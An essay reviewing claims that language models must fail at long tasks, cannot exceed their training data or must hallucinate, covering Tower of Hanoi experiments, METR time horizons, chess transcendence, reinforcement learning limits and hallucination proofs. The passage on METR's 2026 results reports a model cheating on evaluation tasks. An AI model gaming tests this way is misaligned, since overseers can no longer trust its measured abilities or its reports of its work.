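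*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply by Alex Lawsen that was written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, made two objections. The first was that the test confused an inability to reason with a limit on how much a model can write. This is only partly convincing. At about ten tokens a move, the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes some 2,500 tokens, so the length of the answer alone cannot explain a failure there, though a model might reach its token limit while reasoning. The second objection was that the scoring counted models as failing some puzzles that had no solution. This is decisive for those puzzles, but it doesn't apply to the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution.

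Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, and made a separate request for each of the 1,048,575 moves. Each request contained the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the new position, which went into the next request. The requests left out the earlier history, so its length and mistakes could not mislead the model.

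The system kept asking for the same move until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If each attempt is right with probability $p$, and all wrong attempts agree, the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With an error rate of one in 1,000 and a lead of three votes, the system would choose wrongly about once in a billion moves and have a 99.9% chance of moving all 20 disks correctly. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step. The actual run used a lead of three, and every move was correct.

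The mistakes in Meyerson and colleagues' system were not independent. Two trial runs on 10,000 positions had no mistakes in common, but in the full run the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance. One move took 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded replies that were very long or in the wrong format because these were more likely to be wrong, and this reduced shared mistakes.

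The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, so the experiment tested how well the system could carry out a plan. They acknowledge that a short conventional program could also solve the puzzle exactly. Many real tasks are harder to divide, and it may not be clear when two answers to a step agree. But the experiment is a direct counterexample to the claim that a system built on an autoregressive model with a fixed error rate must fail at a task of a million steps.

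### Do AI agents have a half-life?

AI agents, which use tools to work through a task, provide evidence from less artificial work. The research organisation METR compares how often agents complete tasks, mostly in software, with how long those tasks take people. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds in half of its attempts.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's data roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute a task takes a human. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. An agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, and doubling the length of a task would square its chance of success. The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was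 about a quarter, 15 minutes compared with 59.

People did better on long tasks than a half-life would predict. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant half-life would then imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the figures might mix people of different ability.

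Hamilton (2026) fitted the same kind of data with a Weibull curve, in which the chance of failure can change as a task goes on:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the success rate on tasks of length $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the timescale. A $\kappa$ of 1 gives a constant half-life, and a lower value means the risk of failure declines as a task goes on. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that agents probably do not have a constant half-life.

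This change of mind may have been premature. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of this shape can arise even if the risk is constant within every task, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failure per minute on half the tasks and 10% on the others. Its average success rate is 63% on ten-minute tasks and 27% on hour-long ones. The apparent risk falls from 4.7% a minute over the first ten minutes to about 1.7% a minute over the next fifty, since nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

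Zhao also tested whether the same opening steps are harder when the task is longer. Qwen3-8B worked through 100 chains of simple arithmetic, eight times each. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to 48 steps. A second model showed a larger drop. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop in Qwen3-8B and about half in the second model. The error rate per step can therefore depend on the length of the task, which LeCun's formula does not allow for.

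Agents can now complete much longer tasks than in early 2025, but how much longer is now hard to measure. In June 2026 METR reported three possible 50% horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left out those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR (2026) says it is working on tests that can measure higher abilities.

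### Form, rate and assumptions

LeCun's formula has a sound form for tasks where every step must be correct and mistakes are never fixed. It explains the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi better than a sudden loss of reasoning does, and an exponential curve fits METR's data at least roughly.

The error rate has fallen. Even on the strictest scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about eleven times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, though METR revised its tasks in between. If each model's chance of failure per minute of human work is constant throughout a task, that chance fell by a factor of about eleven in about 16 months. LeCun is right that training will not reduce the error rate to zero, but a model can usually complete a task of $n$ steps if its error rate per step is well below $1/n$.

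The argument that small errors must add up to failure assumes that errors are permanent, which is false of many current systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that newer agents were much better than an older version of GPT-4 at adapting to their mistakes instead of repeating them. The same reasoning would also wrongly predict that computers fail at long computations. Computer memory and communication lines have small error rates too, but computers can run for billions of steps because engineers build in error correction.

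## The claim that a model cannot exceed what it learned from

Because language models learn from text that people wrote, many people expect them to be no better than the writers. A second version of the argument is that later training with reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable, but only brings out what the base model could already do.

### Outplaying the players in the training games

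Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested the first version with chess. They trained small transformer models to predict the next character in records of human games from the website Lichess. The models received each game's moves and result, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500.

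The first two networks reached ratings of about 1500, although the paper elsewhere gives the first a rating of about 1450. Even at 1450, the first network should score about 93% of the points against a player rated 1000. The third network did not surpass the players it had learned from.

The result depended on how the networks chose their moves. A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable outputs. At temperature $\tau$, an option whose original probability is $p_i$ gets the new probability

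$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

If a model gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, it plays them at those rates at a temperature of 1, but at 0.1 it plays the first more than 99% of the time. The networks surpassed their training players only at low temperatures. They reached about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, where they nearly always played the most likely move.

At a temperature of 1, the sceptical argument is correct, and Zhang and colleagues prove it for an idealised case. They suppose that each of $k$ experts is equally likely to have supplied any training example, and that the model copies the resulting mixture perfectly. If $R(f_i)$ is the average score of expert $i$, the model's average score is

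$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

because an average cannot be higher than the highest number in it. Using such a model is like asking a randomly chosen expert each time.

Choosing the likeliest output is more like taking a vote. Imagine five judges who answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has probability

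$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.68$$

With 101 such judges, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. But voting doesn't improve accuracy if the judges always make the same mistakes, and the same is true of repeated attempts by one model.

A vote also helps when experts know different things. Imagine a test divided equally among chemistry, history and music, with four options per question. Three specialists each know one subject perfectly and guess on the other two, so each scores 50%. On any question, one specialist knows the answer and the other two guess, so the average of their answers puts 50% on the right option and about 17% on each wrong one. A model that copies this average and always gives the most likely answer gets every question right.

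Zhang and colleagues think the third chess network failed because the players it learned from made less varied mistakes. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays roughly like one rated 1500 who also makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of a player rated 1500 compared with one rated 2000. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players' choices varied less as the rating limit rose. This fits the explanation, but three networks are too few to confirm it.

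The gains came mostly from a small number of positions. In the first network's games, low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0% on average, but by more than five percentage points in some positions. This is what one would expect if the network mainly avoided blunders some of the players would have made. Zhang and colleagues say they have no evidence of a model finding solutions that no human expert could devise.

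The proof about a temperature of 1 also applies less well to ordinary text than to chess. It assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, but chemists mostly write about chemistry and historians about history. A model that perfectly copied chemists on chemistry and historians on history would answer more questions correctly across the two subjects than either group, even at a temperature of 1.

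### When predicting a text is harder than writing it

A writer's skill may be the wrong standard for a system that predicts the writer's text. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of a medical report. The report describes a patient who becomes confused and starts to shake, then gives the level of ammonia in the patient's blood. The doctor only had to copy that level from a laboratory result, but a model has to predict it from the earlier part of the report, so training rewards the model for knowing more medicine than the doctor needed to write the sentence.

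*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, an essay in the newsletter AGI Friday, extends this to a disease that no doctor understands. Doctors might record that bat farmers come in with a cough and later develop a fever, without knowing why. A model that learned to predict the course of each case would have something like a theory of the disease, which the doctors lacked.

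This could work only if the records contain enough information to find the pattern. If nothing earlier in a report helps predict the ammonia level, the model can learn only how often doctors write "normal" and how often they write "elevated".

Text may be too hard to predict even when it contains all the information needed. Someone can multiply the primes 1009 and 1013 and write "1,022,117 = 1009 × 1013". To predict the end of this line from the beginning, a model has to factor the number, which is harder than multiplying. Multiplying primes hundreds of digits long is still easy, but widely used encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring the product. The writers' abilities therefore do not limit the model's, but some of what they wrote may be infeasible to predict.

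### Interpolation, extrapolation and hyperpolation

A stronger form of the first version is that models only interpolate, meaning they fill gaps between examples in their training data. On this view, a model might outperform any one chess player or doctor but could not produce a fundamentally new idea.

In mathematics, to interpolate is to estimate a value at a point within the *convex hull* of the known examples. The convex hull of a few points on a sheet of paper is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. By this definition, it is false that models only interpolate. Suppose each example consists of 10,000 independent measurements, and a model has 1,000 examples. On any one measurement, a new example exceeds all the old ones with probability 1/1,001, and falls below them all with the same probability. The chance that it lies within the old range on every measurement is

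$$\left(\frac{999}{1001}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.000000002$$

An example is outside the convex hull of the training data if any one of its measurements is outside the range seen in training. With many measurements, this almost always happens, so the model has to go beyond its data. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) makes the general point that, as the number of measurements grows, the chance that a new example lies in the convex hull falls to zero unless the number of training examples grows exponentially.

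Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, offers a better way to state the sceptic's idea. Suppose all the known points lie on a straight line drawn across a sheet of paper. Estimating a value between two of them is interpolation, and estimating one further along the line is extrapolation. Ord calls estimating a value off the line *hyperpolation*. More generally, hyperpolation means generalising in a direction in which the examples do not vary.

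This may seem impossible, but sometimes the known slice belongs to a simpler whole. Ord's main example is the curve

$$f(x) = \cos\!\left(\sqrt{x^2 + 400}\right)$$

The 400 looks arbitrary until someone replaces it with $y^2$. The result is

$$f(x,y) = \cos\!\left(\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}\right)$$

which describes circular ripples spreading from a point, like those from a stone dropped in a pond. The original curve is the slice of this pattern 20 units from the centre. Someone who knew only the slice could therefore make a good guess at the height of the surface elsewhere.

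Ord suggested that the AI systems of 2024 lacked fundamental creativity because they were weak at hyperpolation. He acknowledged that this was hard to measure. As suggestive evidence, he mentioned that general-purpose models did not seem to have produced any new results in mathematics or science.

Ord also described an exception. Some AI systems turn a single photograph into a short video, extending it in time, a direction in which the photograph contains no information. They can do this because they were trained on many still images together with what happened next. Similarly, a language model's training text includes many accounts of how people extended old ideas in new directions, so the model might learn something about how to do this. Given this possibility, the sceptic cannot infer that a model is generally unable to hyperpolate only from the fact that it learned from examples.

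### New mathematics in 2026

In May 2026, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Quanta Magazine (2026) called it the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model, and reported that it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Someone who thinks that models only recombine human ideas could accept this result without changing their view, because both branches already existed.

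The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is harder to explain this way. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), the conjecture is roughly that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is acceptable. OpenAI released an AI proof on 6 October 2026, along with hundreds of other results. The proof came with a certificate in Lean, a computer language that lets a program check every step.

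*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a test of a few symbols can detect errors. Moshkovitz said the new code was neither of the standard ones, the long code and the short code, and called it "some alien craziness". This was a first impression, written on the night of the release when hardly anyone had understood the proof, but she was well placed to recognise a familiar method.

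Another result contradicted what many experts believed. The usual method of multiplying two $n$ by $n$ tables of numbers takes about $n^3$ steps, and researchers had spent decades looking for the smallest possible exponent. OpenAI's October results lowered the record from about 2.37 to 9/4, using a completely different approach. In November, OpenAI proved that no method can do better. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the smallest exponent was 2. He had expected that proving it was above 2 would be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP.

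Zhang and colleagues' explanation of the chess results does not apply here. A majority vote among experts can remove their individual mistakes, but none of those experts had a proof, and many favoured the wrong answer.

A sceptic who calls even the new code a recombination because every proof combines known rules of logic must also deny that human proofs can be original. Ord's concept does not settle the matter, because it is exactly defined only when the examples have coordinates, and nobody has assigned coordinates to mathematical ideas.

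The 2026 results undermine the evidence Ord gave in 2024. They also show that a model can produce important results that none of the people who wrote its training text had found. They do not show that imitation alone is enough, because OpenAI has also trained its reasoning models with reinforcement learning since o1.

*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* reports a useful distinction by Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, between three ways an AI system could solve an open problem. It could work through a very long argument, connect two fields, or construct a new body of theory. The Erdős counterexample connects two fields. Moshkovitz's description of the new code sounds more like construction, though a single code is much less than a new body of theory. It is too early to classify some of the other results. *The stochastic parrots have apparently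 proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof Levent Alpöge obtained with Anthropic's models is 17.4 million lines of Lean, but a formal proof can be that long even if the idea behind it is elegant.

Ord's account of evolution suggests how a system might exceed the examples it learned from. New kinds of organism use the same four DNA letters as old ones, so random mutations can in principle produce the DNA of any organism, and the environment then tests the result. Likewise, a language model can write any proof with the tokens it already has, and a program such as Lean can check it. The difficulty is proposing good candidates often enough to find one that works.

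### Does reinforcement learning only bring out old abilities?

The second version of the argument is about whether reinforcement learning can overcome this difficulty. Researchers usually study it with problems whose answers a program can check, and measure a model's range with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability $p$, then

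$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions further trained with reinforcement learning. The versions trained with reinforcement learning did much better with one attempt, but the base models generally overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The table gives the scores of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, at different stages of training.

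| Training steps | Olympiad-level problems, 1 attempt | Olympiad-level problems, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training then makes it always solve the first problem and never the second. Its score with one attempt rises from 2% to 50%, while its score with 256 attempts falls from 99% to 50%.

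Yue and colleagues also compared which problems the models could solve. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 at least once, including all 19 that the trained model solved. On a set of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those. They concluded that the reasoning abilities of the trained models "originate from and are bounded by the base model".

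Many attempts can make a model look better than it is. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses, the number of attempts the models had, would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that the model could guess without reasoning, and found the same pattern in the remaining 18 of 30. They also read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems, and found at least one sound solution for most of these problems. The programming results support the conclusion too, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

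The conclusion is still a little stronger than the data support. With 256 attempts on MATH500, models trained with each of the six reinforcement-learning methods that Yue and colleagues compared scored 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points higher than the base model. Most users also don't want 256 answers, especially if they can't tell which one is right. Going from 34.5% to over 74% with one attempt is a new capability wherever only one attempt is practical.

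Yue and colleagues found that *distillation*, or training on worked solutions from a stronger model, made a model of the same design better than its base model at every number of attempts. The limit therefore did not come from the network itself, whose parameters could represent the abilities that ordinary reinforcement learning had not produced.

### Outputs that training never samples

The usual explanation for this limit is that training cannot reward an output that the model never produces. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, spell it out for a common method. For each problem, the model makes a group of attempts, and attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each attempt according to its *advantage*:

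$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one of eight attempts is right, its advantage is about 2.6 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the problem gives the model no reward signal.

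But "never produces" cannot mean "could not produce". A language model turns its raw score $z_i$ for each possible token into a probability with a formula called the *softmax*:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Since $e^{z_i}$ is always greater than zero, every token has a nonzero probability, and so does every finite text. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes in its mathematical setup that the base model could produce any output. In that sense, a base model can already write a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and so can a program that picks tokens at random. If "the base model could already do it" means only that the right output has a nonzero probability, it is true of every task and is no evidence about what training can achieve.

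The practical limit is the number of samples. Suppose a proof takes 10,000 tokens, and the base model gives each correct token a probability of 90%. The chance of producing that text in one attempt is about $10^{-458}$. Other texts would also prove the theorem, but no realistic number of attempts would make up for odds this low. By contrast, if the model solves a problem 1% of the time, about one in thirteen groups of eight attempts will contain a success.

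The way a model generates text can also rule out rare outputs. Yue and colleagues tested models with a common setting that keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 95%, and discards the rest. A model cannot produce a solution that needs a discarded token, so the limit they measured depends partly on this setting.

Training cannot reward an output that the model never samples, but it can still make that output more likely. All of a model's outputs depend on the same parameters, so rewarding success on one problem can make the model more likely to solve another. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and a model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts, so if a test allowed 256 attempts, all of them would almost certainly fail. If training on shorter tasks raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it will succeed on about 12% of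 attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues for a similar mechanism, in which training on parts that a model can already solve creates longer chains of reasoning that were absent before.

The Go program AlphaGo Zero is a good reason not to treat a model's starting point as a limit on its ability. In 2017 it began with random play, used no human games, and surpassed the best human players after three days of playing against itself, according to If Anyone Builds It. Nobody would say that training only brought out skill the program already had, even though its untrained network gave some probability to every move it would later make.

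Yue and colleagues point out that there are vastly more possible texts than possible moves in Go, so a language model that started from nothing would hardly ever receive a reward. It has to start from pretraining, which keeps its attempts close to what it already tends to write. In Go, one side also wins every game of self-play, so the program always has some successful moves to learn from, while a language model can fail a hard problem every time.

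### When new abilities appear

Experiments with small, controlled tasks help explain when reinforcement learning adds something new. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small language model arithmetic with scrambled symbols for the numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. They taught one copy of the model to reason forwards from the start, another to reason backwards from the result, and a third to use either method at random. All three got about 80% of short problems right.

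Reinforcement learning on longer problems then raised the third copy to at least 95%, because it learned which method suited which problem. The forward-only copy levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only copy at about 50%, and neither discovered the other method. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning selects and improves strategies that a model already has. The experiment used one small model on one kind of task, so it shows that training can fail to find a simple new strategy but not that it always will.

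Other researchers have asked whether models can combine skills they have learned separately. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills but struggled with problems that needed two of them together. On problems that called for a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that models needed to train on tasks that combined skills, because practice on each skill separately was not enough.

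Reinforcement learning works better when the model has a realistic chance of success. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used a task from Yuan and colleagues (2025) that involves simple operations on strings of letters. Reinforcement learning substantially improved the model's performance on new combinations of these operations. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) used chains of four operations, drawn from a set of 21, and found that reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3%. Training first on worked examples of combinations brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

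*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) varied the difficulty of the problems used in reinforcement learning. The base model had trained on problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of that size improved the score with one attempt but not with 128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the model's range, improved both scores. Training only on problems that a model can already solve would therefore understate what reinforcement learning can do.

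Cai and colleagues used this idea to train several models to outperform their base versions. They gave each model 256 attempts at every problem to find the ones at the edge of its ability. In each of three rounds, the model studied worked solutions to 20 of these problems before reinforcement learning. On average, scores with 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered them by 0.5. The worked solutions came from a teacher, so part of the gain is closer to distillation than to discovery, though they covered only 20 problems a round.

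Longer training may also work without a teacher. Cai and colleagues cite evidence from ProRL, a 2025 project, that prolonged and carefully controlled reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve. But in *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training and found more problems that only the original model solved than problems that only the trained model solved. Both findings can be true, because Wu and colleagues measured the net change at a fixed number of attempts, and a model can gain some abilities while losing others.

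So Yue and colleagues' result describes many training runs well, but is a poor basis for predicting what reinforcement learning can never do. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests that developers choose data for late pretraining by whether it supplies the skills that reinforcement learning will need, instead of by how much it immediately raises test scores. Forecasters can similarly test whether a base model that fails all 256 attempts at a task can do the parts and sometimes combine two of them, because a model that can do both gives reinforcement learning something to reward.

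## Proofs that language models must hallucinate

Even a language model that can prove new theorems may give a wrong birthday or cite a court case that never happened. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations, and several have published proofs that language models must produce them. The proofs use the word in different senses:

- Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, imagine a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, there is some question it gets wrong. One error among infinitely many questions is enough.
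- Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, count false statements about "arbitrary" facts, which nobody could work out from a rule. They ask what share of a model's statements are false.
- Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, count any plausible falsehood, but treat "I don't know" as a valid answer.

### A truth that contradicts every model

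Xu and colleagues use diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor developed in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The argument has three steps:

1. List the models as $h_0, h_1, h_2, \ldots$. Any list that a computer could generate will do, and a model at two stages of training counts as two entries.
2. List every possible question as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$.
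3. Define the correct answer to each question $s_i$ as something other than the answer that model $h_i$ gives.

The correct answer to each question $s_i$ is defined to differ from model $h_i$'s answer, so every model is wrong about its own question. A computer could work out these correct answers by running each model on its own question and changing the result. In a stronger version, the correct answer to $s_i$ differs from the answers of all the models from $h_0$ to $h_i$. Each model is then wrong about its own question and every later one, so it makes infinitely many errors.

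This proof assumes nothing about language models except that they are computer programs. It therefore applies equally to search engines and pocket calculators, and to people if a computer could in principle reproduce their answers. The proof also defines correct answers without reference to the real world. If the model assigned to the question "What is the capital of France?" answers "Paris", the proof defines the correct answer as something else.

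Xu and colleagues argue that their result applies to the real world because the formal world is part of it. But the proof shows only that, for each model, there is some possible set of correct answers under which it fails, and the real answers may not be such a set. Worst-case results about learning have the same limitation.

They also name some real tasks that are too hard, such as listing every string of $n$ letters from a two-letter alphabet. For 100 letters there are about $10^{30}$ strings, so no model could finish the list, although a model could say so instead of inventing an answer.

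Xu and colleagues say their theorem no longer applies once a model has outside knowledge or tools, because these provide information about the truth beyond the training examples. The exception is narrower than they suggest, because a tool such as a calculator is also a program. A model with a calculator is therefore still a program, and some other set of "correct" answers will contradict it. The calculator does help with real arithmetic, which is what users want.

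### Infinitely many errors that almost nobody meets

The diagonal proof does not show how often a model will be wrong about the questions people ask. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that fails on every question after question 30 makes infinitely many errors, but the chance that a user asks one of them is $2^{-30}$, or about one in a billion.

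Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) turn this observation into a theorem in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They prove that there is a training method that can make the probability of an error as small as anyone likes, whatever the correct answers are, given enough correct examples drawn from the same distribution as the questions people will ask.

Their method memorises answers, so it needs an enormous amount of data. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, there are over 200 trillion possible strings of just ten characters. They also show that, in the worst case, no method could manage with much less data unless it assumed something about the questions or answers. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect real models to become reliable. It does show that frequent hallucinations in practice must come from a model's data, training or limited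 computing power, because the diagonal argument cannot explain them.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala's bound does give a rate, but only for *calibrated* models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated in their sense if the pieces of information it gives a certain probability occur in real text about that often on average.

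The bound concerns arbitrary facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday. A model that has never read such a fact cannot work it out. But it could learn a rule for comparing numbers such as 572 and 120,523, so there is no statistical reason for it to get such comparisons wrong.

Birthdays are arbitrary in this sense. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, all correct, and 20% of them are about someone whose birthday appears only once. The bound then follows in three steps:

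1. Remove one of the statements at random. There is a 20% chance that the remaining text does not give that person's birthday. A new statement from the same source is in almost the same position as the removed one, so about 20% of new statements will also give birthdays that are not in the training text. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.
2. To match real text, a calibrated model must therefore devote about 20% of its own birthday statements to birthdays it has never seen.
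3. It has to guess those dates, and only about one guess in 365 will be right. So about 19.9% of all its birthday statements will be false.

The exact theorem subtracts allowances for chance and imperfect calibration. In Kalai and colleagues' 2025 version, a perfectly calibrated model in this example has an error rate of at least 18%, with 99% probability.

A model could avoid these errors by stating only birthdays that appear in its training text. But it would then give new birthdays a probability of zero, and the training penalty for text with zero probability is infinite. Training to predict text therefore pushes a model towards calibration, and a calibrated model has to guess. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

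The bound also predicts which facts models should hallucinate about. Albert Einstein's birthday appears many times in web text, so there is no statistical reason for a model to get it wrong. This fits McCoy and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 knew famous people's birthdays far better than obscure people's. The titles of books and articles also usually appear more than once, so Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented references must have some other cause. Despite their paper's title, they warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, because later training can reduce it, though this makes the model less calibrated.

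### Generating answers and checking them

Kalai and colleagues extend the argument to other kinds of error by comparing the task of generating valid statements with a task they call Is-It-Valid. The second task is to tell valid statements from false ones in a test with equal numbers of each.

Any language model can double as a checker. If there are $|E|$ plausible false statements, the checker accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and otherwise rejects it. If $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, then

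$$\text{error rate in generating} \;\ge\; 2 \times (\text{error rate in checking}) - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often accepted statements occur in the model's output and how often they occur in real text.

The checker can make two kinds of mistake. It accepts a false statement only if the model gives that statement a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model generates such falsehoods at least as often as they occur in the false half of the test. If the checker rejects some share of the valid statements, calibration means that the statements it rejects, valid or false, make up about the same share of the model's output. Nearly all of these must be false, because there are only $|V|$ valid statements and each rejected one has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The share of false statements accepted plus the share of valid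 statements rejected is twice the checker's overall error rate, since each half of the test counts for half of the total.

If a model has never seen a person's birthday and gives all 365 dates equal probability, each date gets 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364. The checker rejects every date, so it is wrong on the valid half of the test. The formula gives an error rate of at least $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

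This result applies to any system that fits the distribution of text, not just to transformers or next-word predictors, and it connects hallucination to the ordinary reasons classifiers fail. Some of those reasons can be fixed. A trigram model, which uses only the previous two words, cannot determine whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind". If a test uses "She" and "He" equally often, the model must be wrong at least half the time. A model that uses the whole sentence does not have this limitation. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

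### The escape of saying "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The bound allows this because the system is not calibrated, as real text contains far more than the system's answers. They therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models". Xu and colleagues make a similar exception for a model that never answers, since it cannot give a wrong answer.

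Yet models still guess after further training. When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues blame hallucination on the way developers test models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark every answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On such a benchmark, a model that guesses 365 unknown birthdays can expect to gain one point and make 364 false statements, but it still ranks above a model that answers "I don't know" every time and gets no points.

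They propose telling models in advance how confident they should be before they answer. If the threshold is $t$, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with a probability $p$ of being right can then expect to score

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

for answering, which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper says 2, but its own formula gives 3).

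The argument about incentives is convincing but limited. Kalai and colleagues support it with a survey of scoring rules, but they did not train models under different rules to see how much the guessing changed.

### How often leading models guess

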